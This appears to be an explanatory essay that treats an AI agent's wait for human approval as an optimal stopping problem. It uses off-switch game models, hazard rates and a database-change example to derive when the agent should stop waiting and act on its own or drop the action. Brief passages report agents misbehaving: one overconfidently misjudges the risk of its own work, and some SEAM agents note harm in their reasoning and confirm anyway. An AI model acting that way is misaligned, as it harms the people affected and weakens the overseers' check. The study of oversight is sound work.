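# Waiting for a human reply: when the optimal timeout is finite

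## What does an agent decide while it waits for a human reply?

An AI agent is a program that carries out a task over many steps, using tools such as a command line, a web browser or a company's database. Developers often have an agent stop and ask a person for approval before a risky step, and an agent may also stop because its instructions leave something unspecified. The person may be in a meeting, asleep or busy with another agent. Wang, Liu and Wang (2026), in *When Should AI Agents Ask?*, give the example of two coding agents that have stopped to wait for answers from the same person. The first is writing a daily sales report and needs to know which time zone defines a day. The second is writing a checkout and needs to know whether a customer may use a coupon on top of a loyalty discount.

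An agent waiting for a human reply can keep waiting, act without an answer, or drop the action. Waiting delays the work, while acting without an answer risks a mistake that the person would have caught. The agent can reconsider as it waits, so after ten minutes it can still decide to stop waiting in the eleventh. Mathematicians call this an optimal stopping problem. The agent has to choose when to stop, and its choice may depend on everything that has happened so far, which in this case is only that nobody has answered.

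### What a free answer is worth

The standard model of asking a human first comes from a more dramatic question. Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016), in *The Off-Switch Game*, wanted to know when a robot would leave its own off switch working. Their robot has an action in mind, and the action has some value U to the human, possibly negative. The human knows U. The robot has only a probability distribution over it, although its goal is to do well by the human, so both players receive the same payoff. The robot moves first and has three options:

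- take the action at once, which yields U;
- switch itself off, which yields 0;
- announce the action and wait for the human, who either allows it (U) or presses the switch (0).

Wängberg, Böörs and colleagues (2017) stress in *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of The Off-Switch Game* that the off-switch game models any situation in which an agent can hand a decision to a human. For an agent with a pending request, switching itself off means dropping the action.

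A robot that decides alone acts if the action's expected value, E[U], is positive and stops otherwise, so it expects max(E[U], 0). A rational human allows the action exactly when U is not negative, so a robot that defers expects E[max(U, 0)], which is never smaller. If the robot would have acted on its own, deferring avoids the expected loss from the cases where U is negative. If it would have stopped, deferring adds the expected gain from the cases where U is positive. Neither amount can be negative, and both are positive whenever U could be either positive or negative.

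The pause by itself contributes nothing to this. Replace the human with a coin that allows the action with probability p, whatever U happens to be, and deferring yields p·E[U], which never beats deciding alone. The whole gain comes from the link between the human's answer and U. (A human who errs often enough can weaken that link until deferring does worse than acting.)

For always asking to be the best policy, a perfectly rational human also has to know at least as much as the agent. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (Garber, Subramani and colleagues, 2024) gives a small counterexample about deleting files. Only the human knows which of two operating system versions the computer runs, and only the agent knows which version its code suits. If the agent always asks but can't pass on what it knows, the pair can expect a payoff of at most 1. If it runs code for the older version at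 once and asks only about code for the newer one, they can expect 1.75. An approval system can address this by having the agent put everything it knows about the action into the request, and it seems fair to assume that the agent can do so for a short, readable change.

Statisticians and philosophers call the underlying inequality Good's theorem, after a note I. J. Good published in 1967. Under the theorem, a rational agent never expects to do worse by making a free observation before it chooses. *Janina Hosiasson and the Value of Evidence* (Torsell, 2024) gives the proof, which compares an agent that picks the best act for each possible observation with one that must pick a single act for all of them. The human's yes or no is such an observation, and it has value as long as the agent would act differently after a yes than after a no.

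In *Don't Look Now*, Ahmed and Salow take "free" in the theorem to mean that looking uses no money or time, forgoes no opportunity, and doesn't alter anything on which the success of the available acts depends. Waiting for a person can break both conditions, because it takes time and the world may change while the question is open.

Neither trouble can arise in the off-switch game, because the game doesn't model time. The human's answer has no arrival time, and the action is worth the same U after approval as before. Garber and colleagues identify that equality as the assumption that lets the robot get human feedback without losing any value. Freedman and Gleave (2022) drop this assumption in *CIRL corrigibility is fragile*. They note that the human has to put effort into each proposal while the robot stands by, and conclude that an optimal robot will sometimes act on an uncertain proposal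 without asking. Their argument covers whether to ask, but not what the robot should do when it has asked and hears nothing.

Wang and colleagues come closer. In their model, a question stays pending, the human is available in each period with a fixed probability, and each period in which a task remains unfinished adds a penalty. While it waits, the agent can work on other parts of the task, or search old records for the missing fact and withdraw the question if it finds the answer there. It cannot proceed on its best guess, because a task counts as complete only once the agent has the answer from the human or the records. The agent would have a timeout to choose only if it could guess, since it would then have to decide how long to wait for a reply before doing so.

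### A database change

Suppose an agent wants to remove a column from a live database and has found no program that still reads it. If the change is sound, it is worth b = 100. There is a probability q = 5% that the agent has missed something and the change will break a program people rely on, for a loss of L = 1,000 in the same unit. The agent has sent the change to the engineer on duty, who can tell at a glance whether it is sound.

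| What the agent does | Change is sound (95%) | Change is harmful (5%) | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Runs the change without an answer | 100 | −1,000 | 45 |
| Drops the change | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Follows the engineer's answer | 100 | 0 | 95 |

In the first row, running the change has an expected value of 0.95 × 100 − 0.05 × 1,000 = 95 − 50 = 45. Since this is more than 0, an agent that must decide alone runs the change. An agent's *fallback* is what it does without a reply, which is to either take the action or drop it, whichever it expects to be better. The *fallback value*, V_0, is the expected value of that choice at the moment the agent makes it, so here V_0 = 45.

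Once the engineer has answered, the agent runs the change if it is sound and drops it otherwise. The expected value with a reply is therefore V_R = 0.95 × 100 = 95. The *gain from a reply* is G = V_R − V_0 = 50.

That 50 also equals q × L, the expected loss from a harmful change. In nineteen cases out of twenty, the engineer says yes and the agent does what it would have done anyway. Asking helps only in the twentieth, when the engineer says no and prevents a loss of 1,000.

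The *delay cost*, c, is the value the agent loses per unit of waiting time, and for the database it is 1 per minute. The loss grows until a reply arrives or the agent decides to stop waiting. If the engineer answers after 12 minutes, the agent can expect 95 − 12 = 83, well above the 45 it could expect from running the change at the start. If it waits 30 minutes, hears nothing and runs the change anyway, it expects 45 − 30 = 15, which is 30 less than if it had run the change immediately.

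A reply after exactly 50 minutes leaves the agent as well off as if it had acted at once, since 95 − 50 = 45, but this break-even point doesn't determine how long the agent should wait. At minute 49, the agent can't recover the 49 minutes it has already waited, and a reply in the next minute would still improve its position by nearly 50. Whether to wait for that reply depends on how likely it is to come, which none of the numbers so far describe.

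Delay can also reduce the value of the payoff itself. The *discount rate*, r, is the rate at which a payoff loses value with delay, so a payoff of 100 that arrives after a time t is worth 100·e^(−rt) today. Tannira and Bettencourt (2026), in *Why wait?*, find one rule for such decisions across biology, psychology, economics and AI: wait as long as the reward grows faster than the discount rate. A pending request fits this rule a little awkwardly because its value stays at V_0 until the human replies, then jumps to V_R at an unpredictable time instead of growing smoothly. Over the minutes or hours that an approval takes, discounting is usually negligible next to the direct loss from delay, so the database example has r = 0.

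### How likely is a reply in the next minute?

Take 200 past requests to the same engineer, with invented numbers, and count how many were still open as time went by.

| Minutes since the request | Open at the start | Replies in the interval | Open at the end | Share still open, S | Reply hazard, h (per minute) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0–10 | 200 | 80 | 120 | 0.60 | 0.050 |
| 10–20 | 120 | 48 | 72 | 0.36 | 0.050 |
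| 20–30 | 72 | 18 | 54 | 0.27 | 0.029 |
| 30–40 | 54 | 6 | 48 | 0.24 | 0.012 |

The *survival function*, S(t), is the probability that no reply has arrived by time t. In the table, its estimate is the share of requests still open at that time. After 20 minutes, 72 of 200 requests were still open, so the estimate is 0.36. The name comes from survival analysis, the branch of statistics that studies the time until an event, historically often a death.

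The *reply hazard*, h(t), or reply rate, is the rate at which a reply arrives at time t, given that none has arrived before t. In the first row, the number of open requests falls from 200 to 120 over ten minutes, an average of about 160. Together, the requests waited about 160 × 10 = 1,600 minutes and received 80 replies, so the estimated hazard is 80 / 1,600 = 0.05 per minute. An agent that is still waiting therefore has about a 5% chance of getting a reply in the next minute.

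The second row shows why the hazard is the number to watch. Replies drop from 80 to 48 because fewer requests were still open. Each open request had the same chance of a reply as before, since 48 / 960 is again 0.05. That chance falls only in the third row. NIST's *Assessing Product Reliability*, a handbook chapter from the US standards agency on how long machine parts last, compares the hazard to a car's speedometer, which shows the speed at one instant and may show a different speed the next. The hazard covers only parts that have not yet failed or, in this case, requests that have not yet been answered.

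Either function determines the other. As Rodríguez, in *Survival Models*, derives it, with f(t) for the probability density of reply times,

h(t) = f(t) / S(t)  and  S(t) = exp(−∫₀ᵗ h(x) dx).

The probability that the human still hasn't replied falls exponentially with the total hazard accumulated so far. A hazard of 0.05 per minute for twenty minutes adds up to 1, and exp(−1) is about 0.37. The table gives 0.36 because of averaging within each row. In the simplest case, the hazard h never changes, and the wait follows an exponential distribution with an average of 1/h, or 20 minutes at a hazard of 0.05. The hazard is constant in the model of Wang and colleagues, where the human is available with the same probability in every period, as long as only one question is pending.

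After 40 minutes, 48 requests are still open. Some may get an answer tomorrow, and others never will, because the engineer missed the message or assumed a colleague had dealt with it. Rodríguez discusses the same difficulty with marriage, since some people never marry. The average waiting time is undefined for a group that includes such cases, but the hazard and the survival function are still well defined. An agent can therefore estimate how likely a reply is in the next minute without knowing whether one will ever come.

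### Three possible answers

The agent's plan now depends only on a single number, the *timeout* τ. If a reply arrives before τ, the agent follows it. Otherwise, the agent stops waiting at τ and turns to its fallback.

With τ = 0, the agent runs the database change immediately, for an expected value of 45, so asking the human has no effect. With τ = ∞, it waits indefinitely and never runs the change without approval, losing 1 for every minute without a reply.

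The remaining possibility is a finite timeout, which is the hardest of the three to justify, though most programmers would probably choose it without much thought. Suppose an agent waits 30 minutes and then runs the change. If silence is no evidence about whether the change is sound, the fallback is worth 45 at minute 30, as it was at minute 0, a reply would still add 50, and another minute of waiting still subtracts 1. These values give the agent no more reason to stop at minute 30 than at the start. The timeout is justified only if the reply hazard, the one remaining quantity that can change, has changed in the meantime. The agent has to compare that hazard with a critical reply rate set by the loss from waiting and the gain from a reply.

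## When is another minute of waiting worth its cost?

The critical reply rate comes out of a short calculation. Let J(τ) be the value an agent expects, at the moment it sends its request, from a plan with timeout τ:

J(τ) = ∫₀^τ e^(−rt) f(t) V_R dt + e^(−rτ) S(τ) V_0 − c ∫₀^τ e^(−rt) S(t) dt

The first integral covers the cases in which a reply arrives in time. A reply comes around time t with probability f(t) dt and is worth V_R, discounted by e^(−rt). The middle term covers the case in which the agent reaches the timeout without a reply, which has probability S(τ), and turns to its fallback. The last term is the delay cost. The agent loses c in the minute around t only if it is still waiting then, which has probability S(t). Without discounting, the second integral is therefore the expected number of minutes the agent spends waiting.

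For the database change, where r = 0, the formula shrinks to

J(τ) = 95 − 50·S(τ) − (expected minutes of waiting).

We can estimate both unknowns from the counts for the engineer's 200 past requests. With a timeout of 20 minutes, for example, 36% of requests time out. The total wait across all 200 is about 1,600 + 960 = 2,560 minutes, or an average of 12.8 minutes per request.

| Timeout τ (minutes) | Share with no reply, S(τ) | Expected wait (minutes) | J(τ) |
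|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 0 | 45.00 |
| 10 | 0.60 | 8.00 | 57.00 |
| 20 | 0.36 | 12.80 | 64.20 |
| 30 | 0.27 | 15.95 | 65.55 |
| 40 | 0.24 | 18.50 | 64.50 |

Thirty minutes is the best of the five timeouts. Waiting ten minutes less or more loses only slightly more than 1, while running the change immediately loses about 20.

Scerri, Pynadath and Tambe (2002) give a formula of this shape in *Towards Adjustable Autonomy for the Real World*, which describes software assistants that managed meetings for a research group. At first, an assistant that asked its user a question waited indefinitely for a reply, while colleagues waited in the meeting room in vain. The group then set a five-minute timeout for every question, and one assistant wrongly cancelled the weekly research meeting when its timeout expired. The researchers later built a model in which the value of asking a person and then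 acting at time T has the same parts as J(τ). They note that one can find the best T by setting the derivative to zero.

### The critical reply rate

Lengthen the timeout by a moment. The three terms of J then change at these rates:

- the reply term by e^(−rτ) f(τ) V_R;
- the fallback term by −e^(−rτ) f(τ) V_0 − r e^(−rτ) S(τ) V_0, because S falls at the rate f and the discount factor falls at the rate r;
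- the delay term by −c e^(−rτ) S(τ).

Now add them up, write G for V_R − V_0, and use the fact that f(τ) = h(τ)·S(τ):

J′(τ) = e^(−rτ) S(τ) [h(τ)·G − r·V_0 − c]

The factor in front of the bracket is positive as long as the request may still be open. It is there because a longer timeout makes no difference once a reply has come. Whether J rises or falls therefore depends on the bracket alone. In it, h(τ)·G is what the agent can expect to gain per minute from a possible reply, r·V_0 is what it loses by getting the fallback later, and c is the delay cost. The two sides balance at the *critical reply rate*,

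h* = (r·V_0 + c) / G.

For the database, h* = (0 + 1)/50 = 0.02 per minute, or one reply per 50 minutes. In the first twenty minutes the hazard is 0.05, so a minute of waiting brings 0.05 × 50 = 2.5 on average and costs 1. Between minutes 30 and 40 the hazard is only 0.012, so a minute brings 0.6 on average for the same cost, which is why the values in the table peak at 30.

The same condition appears in other fields. *A model for rational abandonments from invisible queues* (Mandelbaum and Shimkin, 2000) derives it for a caller on hold who can't see the queue's length. A caller who hangs up gets nothing, so V_0 = 0, and the critical rate is the cost of a minute on hold divided by the value of the service. *Optimizing Waiting Thresholds Within A State Machine* (Pandey, Chang and colleagues, 2018) uses it to decide when Microsoft's cloud should reboot an unresponsive server.

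### Where the best timeout can lie

The condition is local because it compares stopping at τ only with stopping a moment later and doesn't account for what happens after that.

J rises while the hazard is above h* and falls while the hazard is below it. A finite timeout greater than zero can therefore be best only where the hazard crosses h* on the way down. Where the hazard crosses h* on the way up, J changes from falling to rising, so a timeout at that point is worse than those just before and after it. An agent that solved h(τ) = h* without checking the direction of the crossing could choose such a timeout by mistake.

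Suppose the engineer is in a meeting for another 20 minutes, can't see messages, and afterwards answers at a steady rate of 0.1 per minute. The hazard is zero until minute 20, when it jumps past 0.02. J starts at 45, falls by 1 a minute until it reaches 25, and then climbs towards 65, the value of waiting without limit (the average wait is 30 minutes, and 95 − 30 = 65). The agent should wait, and minute 20 would be the worst time to give up. If the meeting had 60 minutes left, waiting without limit would be worth only 95 − 70 = 25, so the agent should run the change immediately. The hazard at minute zero is the same in both cases, so the agent can't tell them apart by looking only at the next minute.

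This matters because the condition is tempting to use as a rule of thumb. *Optimum waiting thresholds*, a blog post about whether to wait for a bus or walk to work, reduces it to the advice to "go with the option that gives you a higher hazard rate" at any time. An agent that followed this advice literally would run the change at the start of the 20-minute meeting and give up 20.

In the theory of optimal stopping, a one-stage look-ahead rule compares stopping now only with stopping one step later. Ross (1969) defined the continuous-time version, in which the step is infinitesimal. As Ferguson explains in *Monotone Stopping Rule Problems*, the rule can err only by stopping too early. When one more step is better than stopping, continuing is right because at least one plan that continues beats stopping. But even when one more step is worse, a longer wait may be better. Stopping is safe in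 a monotone problem, where one more step never becomes worthwhile again once it has stopped being so. (Problems with no final date need a further technical condition.) For a pending request, the monotone condition is that the hazard has dropped to h* or below and will stay there.

An agent therefore needs to compare only a few timeouts: every time at which the hazard crosses h* downward, zero if the hazard starts at or below h*, and infinity if the hazard doesn't eventually settle below h*. Mandelbaum and Shimkin show that for a hazard that first rises and then falls through h*, at most two candidates remain, leaving at once and leaving at the downward crossing.

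The agent then has to compare the candidates by total value. Adding up the slope of J from zero gives a convenient form for this:

J(τ) = V_0 + ∫₀^τ e^(−rt) S(t) [h(t)·G − r·V_0 − c] dt

An agent that doesn't wait gets the value of the fallback. Lengthening the timeout adds to this value while the hazard is above h* and subtracts from it while the hazard is below h*. Later periods count for less because the agent is less likely to still be waiting. A second period when replies are likely is worth waiting for only if it adds at least as much as the slow period before it subtracts.

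### Waiting without limit

One comparison on the list needs only an average. Suppose the agent has waited until time t and heard nothing. The *mean residual wait*, m(t), is the expected further wait for a reply, given the silence so far:

m(t) = (1 / S(t)) ∫ₜ^∞ S(x) dx

Without discounting, stopping now is worth V_0, and waiting for as long as it takes is worth V_R − c·m(t). Waiting without limit therefore beats stopping now when

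m(t) < G/c.

For the database, G/c is 50 minutes. Unlimited waiting is therefore worthwhile at the start of the 20-minute meeting, when the mean residual wait is 30 minutes, but not at the start of the 60-minute meeting, when it is 70 minutes.

Without discounting, if there is any chance that no reply will ever come, the mean remaining wait is infinite, so with a positive delay cost, waiting indefinitely is worse than stopping now. Discounting at rate r limits the present value of a delay cost of c per unit time to at most c/r, even if the wait never ends. Waiting indefinitely is then better than stopping now if E[e^(−rX)] > (r·V_0 + c)/(r·V_R + c), where X is the remaining wait, V_R is the value of a reply when it arrives, and V_0 is the value of stopping now.

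Scerri and colleagues make this comparison at every moment up to a deadline, after which further delay does no more harm. In their model, the agent should plan to take the decision back eventually if, at even one moment, the expected harm from leaving it with the human exceeds the difference in quality between the human's decision and its own. This is because a plan that stops waiting at that moment is better than one that never stops.

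Without discounting, the two thresholds are reciprocals: a hazard of 1/50 per minute and a mean wait of 50 minutes. It's easy to conclude that the two tests are really one. They agree only as long as the mean residual wait doesn't change. *Mean Residual Life Orders*, a book chapter on comparing random lifetimes, gives the general relation:

h(t) = (m′(t) + 1) / m(t)

If m is constant, then h = 1/m, and the hazard is above h* exactly when the mean wait is below G/c.

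If the expected wait shrinks as time passes, the hazard is lower than 1/m, so waiting one more minute may not be worthwhile even though the whole wait is. The 20-minute meeting is an extreme case. Each minute of silence brings the expected reply one minute closer, so m′ = −1 and h = 0/30 = 0.

If the expected remaining wait grows as the silence continues, the hazard is higher than 1/m. Suppose the mean residual wait has reached 60 minutes and is increasing by 0.8 minutes per minute. The hazard is then (1 + 0.8)/60 = 0.03. Waiting without limit would be worse than stopping, since 60 is more than 50, but the next minute is still worth waiting, so the agent should keep waiting for now and stop later.

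Sometimes both tests fail, and finding the best plan requires comparing all timeouts. Suppose the engineer will look through requests only once, during a five-minute break that starts 20 minutes from now, and has a one-in-five chance of overlooking this one. At minute zero the hazard is zero and the mean residual wait is infinite, so neither the next minute nor an unlimited wait is worth its cost. But if replies are spread evenly over the break, a timeout of 25 minutes, just after the break, is worth 0.8 × (95 − 22.5) + 0.2 × (45 − 25) = 62, compared with 45 for running the change immediately.

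### Deciding in advance or minute by minute

If silence is all an agent observes, reconsidering every minute whether to keep waiting can't do better than the best timeout chosen at the start.

Whenever such an agent reaches minute 12 with its request still open, it has seen exactly twelve minutes of silence, so any rule it follows will give the same decision each time. The same is true of every other minute. The first minute at which the rule has it stop is therefore fixed, and the agent could have worked it out before sending the request. *Single jump filtrations and local martingales* (Gushchin, 2020) proves the general result that, when all randomness appears at the time of a single event, a stopping rule that can take effect before the event does so at one fixed time. Choosing among timeouts at random wouldn't help either, since a random choice has an expected value that is an average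 of theirs.

The agent will also have no reason to change the timeout later. After twelve minutes of silence, it has lost the same amount under every longer timeout, so whichever of them was best at the start is still best. Mandelbaum and Shimkin show that this requires the loss from waiting to remain as first assumed and the person waiting to update the expected wait by Bayes' rule. A caller who gets angrier on hold than expected will break the first condition, though a program should be less prone to this.

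This also simplifies the search for the best plan. Ferguson discusses a one-time look-ahead rule, under which the agent continues if any fixed future stopping time has a higher expected payoff than stopping now. The rule is exact here because the agent has nothing to observe except silence. In most problems it is an approximation, because the agent may learn something along the way that should change its plan.

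An agent that can see read receipts or calendar entries may do better than it would with any single timeout. For example, if two requests have each waited 12 minutes and the engineer has opened only one, the agent can treat them differently.

### What the calculation assumes

The formula for h* rests on five assumptions.

- The agent knows the distribution of reply times. Mandelbaum and Shimkin assume this of their callers too, but doubt that real callers ever learn it perfectly, above all for very long waits, which they seldom sit through. Wang and colleagues likewise assume that the agents know the parameters of their model or have estimates of them. The sections on silence and on reply records drop this assumption.

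- The delay cost is steady. If it changes over time, the same derivation gives a critical rate that moves with it, h*(t) = (r·V_0 + c(t))/G. A reply hazard that never changes can then still end up below the critical rate, because the rate has risen past it. Shimkin and Mandelbaum (2004), in *Rational Abandonment from Tele-Queues*, find that callers give up after a finite wait when the cost of waiting grows faster than in proportion to time.

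- The gain from a reply is fixed. Scerri and colleagues consider this reasonable for questions about static facts or preferences, and less so where the information behind the decision changes. An agent that goes on testing its database change while it waits may become surer of it, which raises V_0 and shrinks G. The rate at which V_0 grows then also enters the bracket in J′, as a benefit of waiting.

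- There is one question and one human. Wang and colleagues show what changes when several agents share a person. Suppose the person is available in half of all periods, and two agents can do nothing more without an answer, at delay costs of 4 and 1 per period. The person should answer the costlier question first, which makes the other agent wait two extra periods on average, for an extra cost of 2. An agent that sets its timeout alone ignores such costs to others. The right order can even depend on a third question: in one of their examples the person should answer A before B when only those two are waiting, but B before A once C has joined them.

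- Silence says nothing about the action. J uses the same V_0 at every timeout. An engineer who approves good changes in seconds and puts off the doubtful ones would violate this, and the agent's fallback would lose value with each minute of silence. The section on silence takes up this case as well.

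## How do the discount rate and the loss from a mistaken action set the threshold?

The loss L does not appear in the formula h* = (r·V_0 + c)/G, but it affects both V_0 and G. For an agent whose fallback is to act, V_0 = (1−q)b − qL and G = qL. Substituting both gives

h* = (r(1−q)b + c)/(qL) − r.

A larger loss lowers h* in two ways. It makes a reply more valuable, because the engineer prevents more harm by refusing a bad change. It also makes running the change without a reply less valuable, so the agent gives up less by delaying it. The second effect appears only when the discount rate is above zero.

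The table varies L for the database change and keeps b = 100, q = 5% and c = 1 per minute.

| Loss L | Fallback | V_0 | G | h* with r = 0 | h* with r = 1% per minute |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | run the change | 70 | 25 | 0.040 | 0.068 |
| 1,000 | run the change | 45 | 50 | 0.020 | 0.029 |
| 1,500 | run the change | 20 | 75 | 0.0133 | 0.016 |
| 1,900 | either | 0 | 95 | 0.0105 | 0.0105 |
| 5,000 | drop the change | 0 | 95 | 0.0105 | 0.0105 |

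At L = 1,000, a discount rate of 1% per minute adds 0.01 × 45 = 0.45 to the loss from each minute of waiting, which raises h* from 0.020 to 0.029. Without discounting, raising L to 1,500 lowers h* from 0.020 to 0.0133, or one reply per 75 minutes. Discounting matters less when L is 1,500 because the fallback that waiting postpones is worth only 20.

### When the agent would otherwise drop the action

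Above L = 1,900, the expected loss qL exceeds the expected benefit of 95, so an agent on its own should leave the column alone. Its fallback is now to drop the change, and an expired timeout ends with nothing done. A reply is still valuable, but for a different reason: the engineer will probably approve a change that the agent would otherwise have given up. The gain is G = (1−q)b = 95, and

h* = c / ((1−q)b) = 1/95 ≈ 0.0105.

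This formula contains neither the loss L nor the discount rate r. L is absent because the agent avoids the loss whether it follows the engineer, who refuses every harmful change, or abandons the change on its own. The discount rate is absent because the fallback is worth zero, so delaying it loses no value.

An agent that could cause a loss of a million should therefore wait no longer than one that could cause a loss of 1,900. The protection against the larger loss comes from what the agent does at the end of the wait, so waiting longer would not add to it.

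If waiting also does no harm that dropping the change would prevent, h* is zero, and the agent can wait without limit, since a yes may still come. Suppose removing the column would cut storage bills. Each day of waiting loses a day of savings, but dropping the change loses all of them, so the lost savings are no reason to give up early. But if a colleague can't start work until the agent decides, the agent has a reason to stop waiting, because dropping the change would let the colleague start.

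The same switch happens when q varies and L stays at 1,000. In general,

G = min(qL, (1−q)b),

which is a special case of a formula that Hadfield-Menell and colleagues derive for any belief about an action's value. G is 10 at q = 1% and 50 at q = 5%. It peaks at about 91 when q is one in eleven, where the agent is indifferent between running and dropping the change, and then falls to 80 at q = 20% and 50 at q = 50%. Without discounting, an agent that sees a 5% risk and one that sees a 50% risk should be equally patient, although the first runs the change when its timeout expires and the second drops it.

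### Does more at stake justify more patience?

Suppose b and L are both ten times as large, at 1,000 and 10,000. With a fixed delay cost of 1 per minute and no discounting, G rises from 50 to 500 and h* falls from 0.02 to 0.002. The agent should now keep waiting even if it expects only one reply per 500 minutes.

With a discount rate of 1% per minute and no fixed cost, making the stakes ten times larger leaves h* at 0.009 (0.01 × 45/50 before, 0.01 × 450/500 after), because each minute of delay loses ten times as much and a reply gains ten times as much. With both discounting and a fixed cost, the same increase lowers h* from 0.029 to 0.011. Raising the stakes further brings h* closer to 0.009 but never below it.

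Whether an agent should be more patient over a large payment than a small one depends on how the delay loses money. People who can't work until the change is done and rented servers that sit idle cost the same per minute whatever the change is worth, so both belong in c. Lost returns are more like discounting. If a change will save money from the day it goes live, one that saves ten times as much also loses ten times as much per day of delay.

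The likeness isn't perfect, because the discount rate in the formula shrinks the harm along with the benefit. The −r at the end of the formula for h* accounts for the reduced harm. But mistakenly deleting a record does just as much harm an hour later. If delay erodes only the benefit, at 1% per minute, the −r disappears and h* starts at 0.039 instead of 0.029.

A discount rate exactly describes the risk that an opportunity will disappear, if that risk is constant. Suppose there is a constant 1% chance per minute that another buyer takes the item an agent wants to order. Waiting a minute then reduces the expected benefit of ordering by 1%. It also reduces the expected harm by 1%, because the agent can't order the wrong item if someone else has taken it.

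In *A Contextual-Bandit Oversight Game with Two-Sided Informational Asymmetry* (2026), the AI loses a fixed amount of payoff when it asks, and in one version of the model the human reacts a round late. Asking can then be worthwhile only if the avoided harm, minus the payoff lost to oversight and discounted by one round, exceeds the payoff lost by asking. The delay multiplies the belief at which asking becomes worthwhile by 1/γ, where γ is the present value of a payoff of 1 in the next round. If γ is 0.9, this threshold rises by about 11%, however large the harm.

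Answering a request also takes human effort. *CIRL corrigibility is fragile* points out that a household robot that asked before picking up each mug would be practically useless. The effort of reading a request doesn't grow while the request sits unread, so it is subtracted from G rather than added to c. If the engineer's attention to one request is worth 5, the gain from a reply falls from 50 to 45 and h* rises to 0.022. For the mug, the effort of answering exceeds any loss the answer could prevent, so the robot should not ask.

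### An engineer who makes mistakes

So far the engineer has always been right. Suppose instead that the engineer gives the wrong answer with probability ε, whether the change is sound or harmful. Some sound changes then don't go ahead and some harmful ones do, so following the engineer is worth (1−ε)(1−q)b − εqL. Subtracting the value of running the change unanswered leaves

G = (1−ε)qL − ε(1−q)b.

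At an error rate of 5%, G = 47.5 − 4.75 = 42.75, and h* rises from 0.020 to 0.023. Half of this engineer's refusals are mistaken, because harmful changes are so much rarer than sound ones that 95% of the harmful changes is the same number as 5% of the sound ones. The agent should still obey the refusals, because the loss from a harmful change is ten times the gain from a sound one.

Wängberg and colleagues let the error rate differ between good and bad actions, which matters for approvals. If an engineer approves every sound change but also half of the harmful ones, waiting for a reply is worth less. The gain is only 25, and h* doubles to 0.04. Even a careful engineer can err for lack of information, as in the file-deletion example of Garber and colleagues.

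For the database, G reaches zero when ε = qL/(qL + (1−q)b) = 50/145, or about 34%. Above that error rate, the agent expects to do worse by following the engineer than by running the change alone, so no reply hazard is high enough to justify waiting.

This doesn't contradict Good's theorem, which assumes that the agent may use an observation as it likes. If the agent could overrule the engineer, it would run the change after a no exactly when G is negative. A reply would then be worth nothing, so the agent would still have no reason to wait for one.

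Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove a similar result for the off-switch game. If the robot is certain of the action's value, deferring is optimal only if the human is perfectly rational. If it is uncertain, and its belief about U follows a normal distribution with mean μ and variance σ², its gain from deferring is

Δ = σ²·E[π′] − |μ|·Pr(C).

Here π′ is how quickly the human's probability of approval rises with U, and C is the event that the human overrules the robot's best guess. The second term is what the robot would lose if the human overruled it at random. The first term has to outweigh the second, which requires an uncertain robot and a human whose answers depend strongly on U. The paper's example of this condition failing is a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool. The car has little uncertainty about what it should do and the toddler's judgement is poor, so the car shouldn't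 offer the toddler an off switch.

The human in their model also makes fewer mistakes when more is at stake. If real people do the same, multiplying every payoff by ten makes a reply more than ten times as valuable, and h* falls even under pure discounting. But people may make more mistakes when a request is complicated. *CIRL corrigibility is fragile* gives the example of a human who wrongly refuses a good plan 10% of the time, and predicts that errors grow with the length of the plan. A 10% error rate in both directions would cut G for the database to 35.5. An agent therefore has more reason to wait for an answer if its request is short.

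Errors also make the gain depend on L when the fallback is to drop the change, because the engineer may approve a harmful change that the agent would have dropped. The gain is then (1−ε)(1−q)b − εqL. At a 5% error rate this is 90.25 − 0.0025·L, which is negative when L exceeds 36,100. In that case, the agent should drop the change without waiting for a reply.

### When the agent misjudges the risk

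An agent calculates h* from its own estimates of q and L, so overconfidence shortens its wait. *The Veto Variable* (2026), a paper on human override, lists both overconfidence and human irrationality as factors that weaken the off-switch result.

Suppose the agent believes that the risk of harm is 1% when it is really 5%. It then calculates G as 10 and h* as 0.1. The engineer's reply hazard never exceeds 0.05, so the agent runs the change immediately, which has a true expected value of 45. Waiting up to 30 minutes would have been worth 65.55. An agent that had the right q but estimated L as 200 would make the same mistake, because without discounting only the product qL matters.

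Too much caution also lowers the value of the plan. If the agent estimates q at 10%, its fallback is to drop the change, and with an h* of 0.011 it keeps waiting past minute 30. If it gives up at minute 40, its plan is actually worth 95 × 0.76 − 18.5 = 53.7, about 12 less than the best plan. The overconfident agent's plan is worth about 20 less than the best plan.

Current evidence suggests that agents are overconfident. In *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026) had agents review patches for 100 programming tasks, each patch written by an agent running the same model. The average estimated chance that a patch would work was 73% for GPT-5.2-Codex, against an actual success rate of 35%. The figures were 77% against 22% for Gemini 3 Pro, and 61% against 27% for Claude Opus 4.5. These estimates understated the probability of failure by a factor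 of about two to more than three. The factors don't carry over directly to q, because a patch that fails its tests isn't the same as a harmful action, and newer models have replaced all three.

Some of this is easy to correct. Kaddour and colleagues nearly closed the gap between GPT's stated confidence and its success rate by rescaling its estimates statistically. But GPT's confidence was only slightly higher for patches that worked than for patches that failed. Rescaling can therefore correct the average q without helping the agent identify which requests deserve a longer wait. Telling the reviewing agents to look for bugs lowered overconfidence by up to 15 percentage points. For Gemini and Claude, it also seemed to help separate good patches from bad ones, though the sample was too small to be sure.

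Training can also improve calibration. In *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?* (2026), rewarding a small model for accurate confidence cut its average calibration error from 0.42 to below 0.12 on simulated household tasks. The model learned to recognise from its first step which tasks it would fail, but was less able to distinguish good from bad attempts at the same task. Such training would therefore help an agent set q for a kind of action more than for a particular action.

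An agent can also overlook harm that it has the facts to foresee. *SEAM* (2026) tested agents on computer tasks in which a fact about a person should have stopped them from confirming an action. Asked just before confirming, they chose to stop in 29–45% of the harmful tasks when the fact was on the current page, but in only 2–14% when they had read it in an email several screens earlier. Some agents noted the danger in their reasoning and confirmed anyway, so even a correct estimate of L may not affect what an agent does.

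### Rare, very large losses

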